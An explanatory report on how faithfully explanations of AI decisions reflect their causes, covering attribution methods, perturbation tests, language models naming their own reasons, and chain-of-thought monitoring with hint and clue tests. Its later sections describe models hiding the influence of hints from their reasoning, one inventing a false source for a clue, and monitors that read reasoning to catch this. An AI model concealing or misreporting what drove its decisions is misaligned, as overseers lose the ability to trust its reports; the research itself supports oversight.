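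Watson and colleagues measure this as a probability. They hold the cited features at the applicant's values, replace the others with values from reference cases, and record how often the model makes the same decision. If the model still approved the application in 80 of 100 trials with income, repayment history and debt held fixed, those three features would have a sufficiency of 0.8.

They used this measure to test the standard top-k list. For each k from one to nine, they compared SHAP's top k features with the best set of k features their own search could find. They did this on a set of German credit records and a set of emails that a model sorted into spam and non-spam. SHAP's features had lower average sufficiency for every k.

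The rival sets had an advantage, because they came from a search for the same quality that the test measured. Still, the result shows that better lists of the same length existed. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all possible combinations of other features, including many unrelated to the final list. Two strong features may also duplicate each other, so the second adds little to the first.

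Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, studied duplication directly in models that rank documents in response to a search query. They measured how well a short list of features could reproduce the full model's ranking, and how well the features left off the list could reproduce it. They scored each ranking by its agreement with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means that half of the document pairs are in the right order.

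One of the models that Singh and colleagues studied used 46 features. The best of their methods picked five that reproduced the original ranking with an average agreement of 0.616, which puts about 81% of pairs in the right order. The other 41 features scored 0.623, so they reproduced the ranking about as well as the five did. Singh and colleagues explain that when two useful features are correlated, a list needs only one of them to reproduce the result, but it must include both to stop the remaining features from reproducing it too. An overseer who learns that five features are enough therefore can't conclude that the other 41 don't matter.

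A list designed for one purpose may do badly at the other. Five features chosen with SHAP for the top-ranked document reproduced the ranking less well, at 0.381, but the remaining features also did worse, at 0.517. For one query, SHAP's list contained only scores for how well the text matched the query, and reached 0.27. A list that replaced some of these with other measures, including PageRank, which rates a page by the links to it, reproduced the ranking perfectly.

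A few features aren't always enough, either. On a larger dataset with 136 features, the best five-feature lists for the same type of model reached only 0.110, or about 55% of pairs in the right order. Part of the shortfall came from the search method, since an exhaustive search for the best three features reached about 0.3, but even that list was a poor substitute for the whole model.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

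Researchers in *formal explainability*, who use logic and proof to explain models, set a stricter standard. They define a *sufficient reason* as a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is *minimal* if removing any feature would break the guarantee. In the earlier terms for judging whether a screen shows enough, this standard sets the tolerated error rate at zero for the question of what the model will decide.

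The loan example shows why such reasons can get long. Suppose the model adds the contributions of its ten features, and each feature could at worst take 0.20 off the score. The applicant is 0.09 above the approval line. The explanation can leave out existing debt because debt already takes off 0.16, so the score could fall by only another 0.04 and she would still be above the line. No other feature can be left out. The next smallest worst-case drop, from recent credit enquiries, is 0.15, which would put her below the line. The only minimal sufficient reason therefore has nine features and omits debt, which ranks third on the officer's screen.

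The officer in the earlier calculation could be certain after eight rows because the ranking limited the size of the hidden contributions. A sufficient reason has no such limit to rely on, and it must hold for every combination of values that the model accepts, including applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with no income and very large savings. Applicants far above the line can have shorter reasons, since more features can be left out before the worst case reaches the line.

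The length of an explanation can change greatly depending on what is allowed to replace the features it leaves out. Watson and colleagues tested a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative on the sentence "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". Anchors, a method that varies the other words at random and accepts a small risk of error, gave six of the seven words as the reason for the negative verdict. When they instead replaced the other words with a single placeholder, "choose" or "even" alone was enough. Calling a set of features sufficient therefore means little unless the explanation also states what could have replaced the rest.

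Finding *one* minimal reason takes relatively few steps. A program can start with the full list and try dropping each feature in turn, which takes ten checks for the loan. But each check has to prove that no combination of values for the free features would change the decision. This is easy for a model that adds contributions, but for neural networks the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Finding the *shortest* reason, or all the minimal ones, is harder still because the number of possible sets doubles with each feature, reaching about 70 trillion for the 46-feature ranking model. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that checking every subset is often impractical, and note that researchers who translate the problem into logic usually accept approximate solutions within a restricted set of possibilities.

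Accepting some risk makes reasons shorter and easier to compute. Anchors and the method of Watson and colleagues both look for sets of features that preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, but their estimates of that probability can be wrong. In a test on 100 credit records with a 90% target, Anchors missed the target on 14, while Watson and colleagues' method met it on all 100 by searching more thoroughly.

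One decision can also have several minimal reasons. If income and repayment history were enough to guarantee an approval, and so were savings and postcode, a screen showing only the first pair would be correct but would hide the fact that the second pair was also enough. Watson and colleagues therefore report a ranked list of sufficient sets and the proportion of cases with the same outcome that they cover together. An overseer checking for discrimination needs something like this list, because a single sufficient reason can't rule out a role for postcode.

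### Pruned graphs of a language model's computation

A list of the words that influenced a language model's answer leaves out all the steps between the prompt and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, represented some of these steps as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes include the pieces of text in the prompt, the model's possible next words, and internal features that researchers can often label, such as one that promotes the names of sports. Each link between nodes has a number, which is how much one node contributes to the next.

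A model's own neurons often mix unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, using features that are easier to interpret. In a small 18-layer model, the best substitute led to the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, the researchers added back whatever the substitute got wrong, in the form of *error nodes*. With these in place, the output matches the original exactly, and each feature's input is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. But an error node has no inputs and no interpretation, like a row in the loan table that reads "unknown, +0.10".

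Ameisen and colleagues calculate two scores from the error nodes. The *completeness score* is the proportion of the inputs to important nodes that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The *replacement score* is the proportion of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words in the prompt. The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate over successive steps. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.80, but only 64% of the influence can be traced back two steps, and 51% three steps.

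For one example prompt, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older kind of substitute, with a separate part for each layer of the model, scored almost as high on completeness (0.78) but much lower on replacement (0.37). Its graphs tend to have longer paths, so an error can interrupt them at more points.

The full graphs are far too big to read, with up to millions of links even for short prompts. The researchers therefore prune them, removing the nodes and links with the least influence on the output. They then recalculate the scores, counting the removed nodes as errors. This is a rare case where one number covers both kinds of loss, the capture loss from the imperfect substitute and the display loss from pruning. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

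| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues could generally remove about nine in ten nodes while reducing completeness by only 20%. This works well for a researcher looking for ideas to test, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, because the removed nodes could include a rare but important influence.

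Most readers see only a diagram with a handful of boxes, which the researchers made from the pruned graph by grouping similar features and selecting the interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not give these diagrams a completeness score, because they often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary.

A graph can also score well and still leave out something important. The method treats the model's *attention* (its selection of which earlier words to draw on) as fixed, so it doesn't explain how the model chose those words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was the right year. The method failed differently on a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the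 scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects the impression of experts who had time to explore each graph. An overseer with many decisions to review would probably gain such insight less often.

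Researchers have since changed how they build and prune these graphs. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own neurons as nodes and leaves its forward computation intact, which avoids the errors of a trained substitute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the substitute but traces contributions from only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to limit memory use, so some truncation happens before anyone decides what to display. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to image generators. Its contributions add up exactly before pruning, so any gap afterwards measures what pruning removed. Each graph explains one internal feature at one position and one stage of generation, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

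In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a language model, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the top of the model's ranking of possible next words. As with the search rankings, this doesn't make the rest irrelevant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that models often have backup paths for the same function, any one of which can perform it. A graph pruned to a single path that produces the right word may therefore leave out another path that would have produced the same word.

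## Testing cited words and reasons by changing the input

An overseer can check whether a cited word affected a decision by changing the input and running the model again, without seeing inside the model. If a screen highlights three words in a message, the overseer can delete everything else and see whether the decision stays the same. The overseer can then restore the other words, delete the three, and see whether the decision changes. The same method works for a reason a language model gives in prose, as long as the reason refers to something in the input that the overseer can change.

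### Keeping the cited words, then removing them

Suppose a bank's program sends a customer's message to the fraud team if it puts the probability of fraud at 0.50 or more (the figures here are invented). It gives 0.92 to "Someone used my card in Lisbon yesterday and I never left Leeds", and the screen highlights "someone", "used" and "card". From those three words alone, the program gives 0.81 and would still send the message to the fraud team, so the words are sufficient. Without them, it gives 0.38 and would not send the message. The words therefore also pass the test of *necessity*, which is whether the decision changes when the cited items are changed or removed.

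DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for highlighted text, turned these two checks into scores. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads the full text x, and let r be the highlighted part. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Researchers who work on text call necessity *comprehensiveness*. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are both drops in probability, so a good highlight scores *low* on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness.

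| Words chosen | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency score | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three highlighted words | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three random words, on average | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The second row provides a comparison, without which a score means little. When DeYoung and colleagues tested a fact-checking model, they ranked words by the model's attention weights, which are often used as highlights. Removing the top-ranked words lowered the probability by 0.037 on average, while removing randomly ranked words lowered it by 0.034, so the attention highlights were hardly better than chance. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability much more, by 0.212.

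On film reviews, attention weights matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME's scores did, but removing LIME's top words lowered the probability more than removing the words with the highest attention weights. A reviewer who judged the highlights by eye would probably have wrongly chosen attention weights over LIME.

DeYoung and colleagues average their scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, which is sensible for comparing methods. But an overseer's screen uses only one cut-off, and a highlight that scores well on average can still fail when it is limited to three words. A lender or bank should therefore test the length it shows.

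The test should record whether the decision changed as well as how far the probability fell. A fall from 0.92 to 0.55 is large but leaves the message with the fraud team, while a smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.49 moves it away from that team.

### Duplicated evidence

A word can matter a lot and still fail the necessity test. Suppose the program gives the message "This is fraud, my card was stolen" a score of 0.95. Removing either "fraud" or "stolen" lowers the score only to 0.94, because the other word is enough to keep it high. Removing both lowers it to 0.30. A tester who removes one word at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

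In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) found the same pattern in Laya, a model that chooses among options supplied by the user. Laya sorted a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York into the category for time conversion, with a probability of 0.997. Deleting the word "horária" ("time", as an adjective) removed almost all of that probability. Laya sorted a request for notifications about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision. The model's confidence did not help distinguish such cases. Across four tests, the rank correlation between confidence and how well the decision survived deletions ranged from −0.38 to +0.25.

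The remedy is to remove words in pairs. For words i and j, the interaction is

p(x) − p(x without i) − p(x without j) + p(x without both)

For "fraud" and "stolen" this is 0.95 − 0.94 − 0.94 + 0.30 = −0.63. A large negative number means the words duplicate each other, and a large positive one means they work only together. The *Shapley interaction index* averages this calculation over all combinations of the other words. In Brom's tests on short messages, it scored 0.90 at detecting redundant evidence, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. Each message had at most eight words or groups of words, so trying every combination took at most 256 runs. For Jev, a commercial model of the same kind, this cost about $0.0006 per decision.

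Longer texts have too many combinations for this. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes a test that needs less computation and evaluates a ranking method across a whole dataset. The test removes the top-ranked words, retrains the model, ranks the remaining words again and repeats. After one of two duplicate words is removed, a good method should rank the other higher.

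An overseer can therefore use the necessity test to show that a decision depended on a factor, but a factor may still have been important even if changing it doesn't change the decision. Suppose a loan form recorded the applicant's nearest bank branch as well as her postcode. Changing the postcode alone might leave the score unchanged, even if the model relied heavily on where she lived.

### Why blanked inputs mislead

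Both tests assume that removing a word only takes away information. But the model must then process a sentence full of gaps, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call such an input *out-of-distribution*.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, a tester replaces it with a blank placeholder and compares the two outputs. The model never saw a lone placeholder in training, so its answer to one depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. The word's importance score then depends on those accidents too, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

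Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They used each method to remove random words from test sentences and measured how far two language models' accuracy fell, reasoning that a smaller fall meant the method produced less unusual inputs. Inserting a placeholder and making the model ignore the word's position worked best. Setting the word's internal representation to zero was up to 10 points worse on one dataset. Averaging over likely substitutes generated by another model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

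Their main remedy was to train the model on blanked inputs too, so each batch contained the original texts and copies with most words removed, under the same labels. This raised accuracy on blanked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points. On questions about Wikipedia passages, it also reduced the best comprehensiveness score found by random search from 56 points to 32. Part of the earlier score had evidently come from the model's odd reactions to blanks.

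Blanks can also push a model towards one particular answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this problem in image models, where testers often remove part of a picture by blacking it out. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant areas changed the model's answer to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible.

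A bias like this distorts the two tests in opposite directions. If blanks push the model towards "healthy", almost any part of a scan will look necessary for a "tumor" verdict and sufficient for a "healthy" one.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on normal and blanked inputs. If pₐ is the share of normal inputs that get answer a, and qₐ is the share of blanked inputs that do, then

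bias = Σ qₐ ln(qₐ / pₐ)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and zero means no shift. If a model labels 50% of unaltered scans "healthy" but 80% of blanked ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Fitting a simple linear correction to the model's output scores reduces the bias, and this often worked as well as retraining or better. The method needs those scores, but some companies that sell access to language models don't provide them.

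Rounding can also hide the effect of deleting a word. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, and most of its decisions were reported as 1.00, so a deletion could weaken a decision without changing the score. Brom could prove that at least one word mattered in 60% to 70% of Jev's decisions, but could identify the most important word in only 17% to 21%.

### What to substitute, and what to compare with

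The safest substitute is something the model might really have encountered. On a loan form, this means another valid income, preferably from a real applicant, because the model may treat an empty box as no income. In text, it might be a different word of the same kind, or a placeholder if the model's training included one. For pictures, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) recommend blurring an area over filling it with one colour in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*. No substitute is neutral, so a tester should try two and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one.

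Random selections of the same length help control for this problem as well as for chance. Deleting three random words makes a sentence about as strange as deleting the three cited words does. If deleting the cited words causes a much larger drop, strangeness alone can't explain it.

A tester should also run the model on an empty input. One version of Laya, which Brom had trained further on Portuguese requests, gave the same answer to an empty message as to the full one in 42% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. For those decisions, any word would look sufficient.

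Passing a test is weaker evidence if somebody chose the explanation to pass it. Hase and colleagues drew many random sets of words for each text, with a limit of about 1,000 model runs, and kept the set with the best sufficiency score. These sets beat LIME's in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset, the model was slightly more confident on the chosen fragments than on the full sentences. This suggests that the search found fragments the model reacts to strongly, which may tell an overseer little about how the model processed the whole sentence.

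### When language models name their own top three reasons

An early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness varied greatly with the model and the task. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a September 2026 study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested newer models on two tasks that resemble real oversight. They tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. They report eight because they count GPT-5.4 once for each of the four levels of reasoning effort at which they ran it.

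In the first task, a model read a client's profile and picked the best match from 13 financial advisors. The 100 clients were invented, and each profile had 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets. In the second task, the model rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each of the 100 prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, drawn from eight categories such as profanity, jailbreak attempts and requests for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model also ranked the three factors it said had influenced it most.

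The models had to choose these factors from a fixed list of names. When they could use their own words, the text changed in about nine in ten positions when the researchers asked again, largely because the models paraphrased. With the fixed list, about a quarter of positions changed.

Pawar and colleagues then scored every factor, cited or not, by changing the input and running the model three times:

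necessity of f = share of runs in which changing only f changes the decision

sufficiency of f = share of runs in which keeping only f preserves the decision

The researchers tested whether a client field was necessary by swapping its value for a very different valid one, such as one from the opposite end of the age range. They tested whether it was sufficient by keeping it and marking the other 17 fields as unknown. For the risky prompts, they deleted either the passage being tested or all the other risky passages, and always kept the ordinary request.

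| Result, averaged over the eight models and settings | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model put its three factors in the same order as the measured scores, and random orders average zero. With three factors and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.5. The advisor figures of about 0.35 therefore mean the order was better than random but often wrong. Individual models ranged from 0.014 (Haiku's necessity correlation on risky prompts) to 0.755 (Gemini's sufficiency correlation on the same task).

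The omission rates in the last two rows matter more for a truncated explanation. In over half of the advisor responses, at least one field the model left out scored higher than one it named. The gap between the tasks is partly due to how many items each leaves uncited. A client has 15 uncited fields that could outscore a cited one, while a prompt with four risky passages usually has one uncited passage, and a prompt with three may have none.

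These rates are better than they sound. Three fields drawn at random from 18 would be exactly the top three only once in 816 tries, yet the models' lists passed the comparison in about 42% of advisor responses. Ties make passing easier than those odds suggest, since a field scored on three runs can usually take only four values. But having so few runs also makes passing harder, because one of the 15 uncited fields may score well by luck.

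The three client fields the model cited had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three best uncited fields averaged 0.561. For sufficiency, the averages were 0.264 and 0.261. An overseer shown the uncited fields instead would have learned about factors with almost as much influence. The model's first choice was usually a strong one, with an average necessity of 0.731, but its third averaged only 0.482.

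Models also seemed to favour some reasons because they were prominent. In the risk task, they cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other category, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more. A team that counted citations to find out what most affects its monitor's ratings would therefore get the wrong answer.

### More reasoning, fewer omissions

GPT-5.4 left out fewer strong factors when it reasoned more.

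| GPT-5.4 reasoning effort | Omissions on sufficiency, advisor choice | Omissions on sufficiency, prompt risk | Correlation of stated order with necessity, advisor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 |

Its ordering of the factors did not improve as steadily (last column). Choosing the right factors and ranking them correctly seem to be separate skills. On advisor choice, for example, Opus 4.6 omitted strong factors less often than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 was better at ordering the ones it cited.

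Pawar and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, to rank every factor in 40 cases from each task. On advisor choice, average necessity fell from 0.359 at third place to 0.208 at fourth, so cutting the list off at three was reasonable on average. But in 55% of responses, at least one factor ranked below third had higher necessity than the weakest of the top three, so an overseer would need a longer list to catch these cases.

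### How far to trust these figures

All the clients and prompts were synthetic. A generator that picks each field from a list of values can produce profiles that few real clients would have, and the omission rate on real profiles could be higher or lower.

A more serious weakness is that Pawar and colleagues changed factors one at a time. Income, net worth and investible assets may all point to the same advisor, so changing any one of them might not change the choice. A model that accurately cited investible assets would get a low necessity score because the other two fields duplicate it. The group comparison doesn't solve this, because it averages the individual scores instead of changing several fields together.

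The size of each change to the input also matters. In a check on two Claude models, replacing the top-cited risky passage with one from a contrasting category changed the rating in 71% of runs on average, but replacing it with a different passage of the same kind did so in only 31%. Any change in the rating counted, even from 4 to 5. The sufficiency test for advisors uses profiles with 17 unknown fields, the kind of unnatural input that Hase and colleagues warn about.

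Language models can also give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore criticises faithfulness tests that treat a single run as definitive. It also notes that asking for an explanation can affect performance. A careful tester would therefore rerun the unchanged input several times, with the same request for an explanation, and count how often the decision flips. If it flips in 10% of runs, a necessity score of 0.10 is no evidence that the cited words or reasons affected the decision.

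None of this justifies assuming that the factors a model names as its top three are the three strongest. An overseer can reasonably start with the first factor a model names, because it is often a strong one. But the overseer shouldn't treat a factor's absence from the list as evidence that it played no part.

### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more favourable conclusion with the prediction test described earlier. Each of 18 models answered a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit, and explained its answer in its own words. Five other language models acted as the readers and predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. In most tasks, the similar question came from a real record that differed from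 the original in at most two features.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it, so the explanation removed 35% of their errors (9.55 / 27.5). Across all 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

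In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited several factors, including low pay and an entry-level job. The researchers then switched to a record with more education and longer service, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer after reading that model's own explanation, but were wrong after reading the other model's.

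That case is unusually clear-cut. When the researchers swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer, across the whole dataset, most of the benefit remained. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other companies' models. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points for every family. This difference is evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, contrary to the doubts about introspection in *From Plausible to Actionable*. But another capable model could have supplied the information behind around nine-tenths of the gain.

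Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. Without an explanation, one predictor wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. The explanation cut this to 18%. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

For the Qwen 3 models, whose full chains of thought the researchers could read, the explanations written for users helped the predictors more than the chains of thought did. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The explanations perhaps helped more because the models had been asked to name the important features in them. This result is some of the best evidence that a short account can be more useful than a long one, at least when the reader's task is to predict a similar case.

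Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation gave a reader no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

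Moral dilemmas like this had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. One of Google's Gemma models had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made the predictions worse. In the income task, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, so the researchers found no general pattern of hiding social bias. They also note that the models had no clear incentive to mislead, and that an average like this isn't enough where safety depends on the worst case.

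### Using the two results together

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A list can omit the third-strongest factor and still help a reader predict similar cases, since the strongest factor usually accounts for most of the decision. The explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were also free prose, which can describe how factors combine, while Pawar and colleagues let explanations name only three factors.

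Explanations can therefore help an overseer form a rough idea of how a model treats a type of case, especially across many decisions. For a particular decision, the explanation is only a lead to follow up, particularly on questions such as whether gender or postcode played a role, because a plausible reason can easily hide the answer.

The lender can test the loan officer's worry about postcode more directly by rerunning the application with several other postcodes that real applicants have given, leaving the rest of the form unchanged. If any of them changes the score by 0.05 or more, the lender's threshold for counting a field as having played a role, the model used postcode, regardless of its explanation. If none does, the lender should next change postcode together with any other field that could reveal where the applicant lives.

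## How much of a model's reasoning its chain of thought contains

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application, writes a page of reasoning, and then approves or refuses the loan. An overseer who reads the whole page still faces capture loss, because the page may omit a factor in the decision, such as the applicant's postcode.

The overseer may also be a *monitor*, a program (usually a language model) that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags problems. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to read. A chain of thought can be unfaithful in some respects and still be monitorable, as long as its omissions don't hide the property the monitor is looking for.

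### Why the text leaves things out

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it runs a limited amount of computation on everything written so far. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down the intermediate results you'd need after the next reset, but not the mental arithmetic between them, and you might use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

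A model's chain of thought can leave out part of its reasoning, and what it does include can mean something other than what it appears to mean. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, illustrate both problems. Each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that calculates the sixth number has to produce the first five on the way. Those five numbers don't show the rule that combines them, and a program that calculated two numbers in each step could write down even fewer. Another program could add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract it again before each calculation. It would still reach 42, but anyone who took its notes literally would be wrong about which numbers it was using.

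People's explanations are incomplete too, as Miller found. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that so many things may influence a decision that listing them all would take an enormous number of words. This is a good argument against demanding complete explanations, but an overseer checking for discrimination wants to know about only one influence, and researchers can test whether a chain of thought reveals a specific influence.

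### The hint test

To test how much of a model's reasoning its chain of thought contains, researchers usually ask the model a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint to the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model changes its answer to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

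In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 mentioned a hint in their chain of thought when they had used it to answer a question. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. Claude's rate was 44% lower on a harder set of questions than on an easier set, and R1's was 32% lower.

Both models are now old, but hints can still sway newer ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and six types of hint. On average, hints changed the answer 20.2% of the time for the least susceptible model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 44.6% for the most susceptible, Qwen3.5-27B. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the same data to compare the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, the two differed in how faithful they were. The rate ranged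 from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. An overseer who sees only the final answer can therefore miss an influence that the chain of thought would have revealed.

The simple version of the test can't rule out that the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study from OpenAI by Guan, Wang and colleagues, corrects for this by running the model many times with and without the hint.

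In an invented example, the lender applies their method by adding a note to 1,000 borderline applications saying that the branch manager favours approval. The model approves 800 of them with the note and 200 without it. The note must therefore account for at least 600 of the 800 approvals, or 75%. Nobody can tell which approvals those are, because some of the 800 would have passed anyway.

A monitor then reads each chain of thought and judges whether the note influenced the decision. Suppose it flags 450 of the 800 approvals, or 56%. Guan and colleagues would divide this by the 75% minimum to get a detection rate of 0.75. A monitor that flagged 600 or more would get the maximum score of 1.

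The monitor also has to avoid false alarms, both when the model refused the loan despite the note and when there was no note. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tell the monitor in every case that the model received the note, so it can't score well just by noticing which prompts lack one. The final score is

g-mean² = detection rate × √(T₁ × T₀)

where T₁ is the share of refusals with the note that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and T₀ is the same share for all the runs without the note. If T₁ is 0.81 and T₀ is 1, the score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

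When the researchers know the right label for each run, the score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models fairly even if they misbehave at different rates.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

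METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the Anthropic test was a poor guide to more complicated reasoning, because a model can read "the answer is D" and answer D without writing anything about it. METR also objected to the multiple-choice format, since a model could guess the right answer without using the clue.

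METR replaced the questions with hard mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, and kept those that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fictional email exchange containing a brainteaser, with an instruction to add 4 to its solution. METR asked each model to solve the clue alone, without reasoning first, and counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave its answer a probability of 1% or less. The three types of clue METR had copied from Anthropic were all trivial, as the models gave their answers probabilities of at least 99%.

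METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought. It found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the chain of thought says the multiplication came from a dream before working out that the answer is 23. This counts as faithful under METR's relaxed standard because the steps are visible, even though the model made up the source. Under a stricter standard, which required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

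The more useful result for an overseer came when METR used another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect clue use. The detector received the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of genuine solutions. Even when the clue was simple enough to use without any written reasoning, it identified 99% of cases on average. A chain of thought can evidently show that a model used a clue even if it never mentions the clue, perhaps because the work that a real solution would need is missing.

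A detector is unlikely to work as well on loan decisions, because a refusal based on postcode can come with the same sensible remarks about income and debt as any other refusal, whereas a real solution to a hard mathematics problem looks very different from a copied answer. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have led them to mention the clues more often. Even with the same accuracy, a detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case if one decision in 1,000 involved the hidden influence.

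Still, METR's results support a general argument about *necessity*, meaning cases where a model can't do a task without written reasoning. If a task takes more steps than the model can perform while producing a single token, it has to write the intermediate results in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) relies on this argument and cites earlier experiments in which models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks. METR suggests that many dangerous kinds of reasoning, such as planning sabotage, are complex enough to benefit from a chain of thought.

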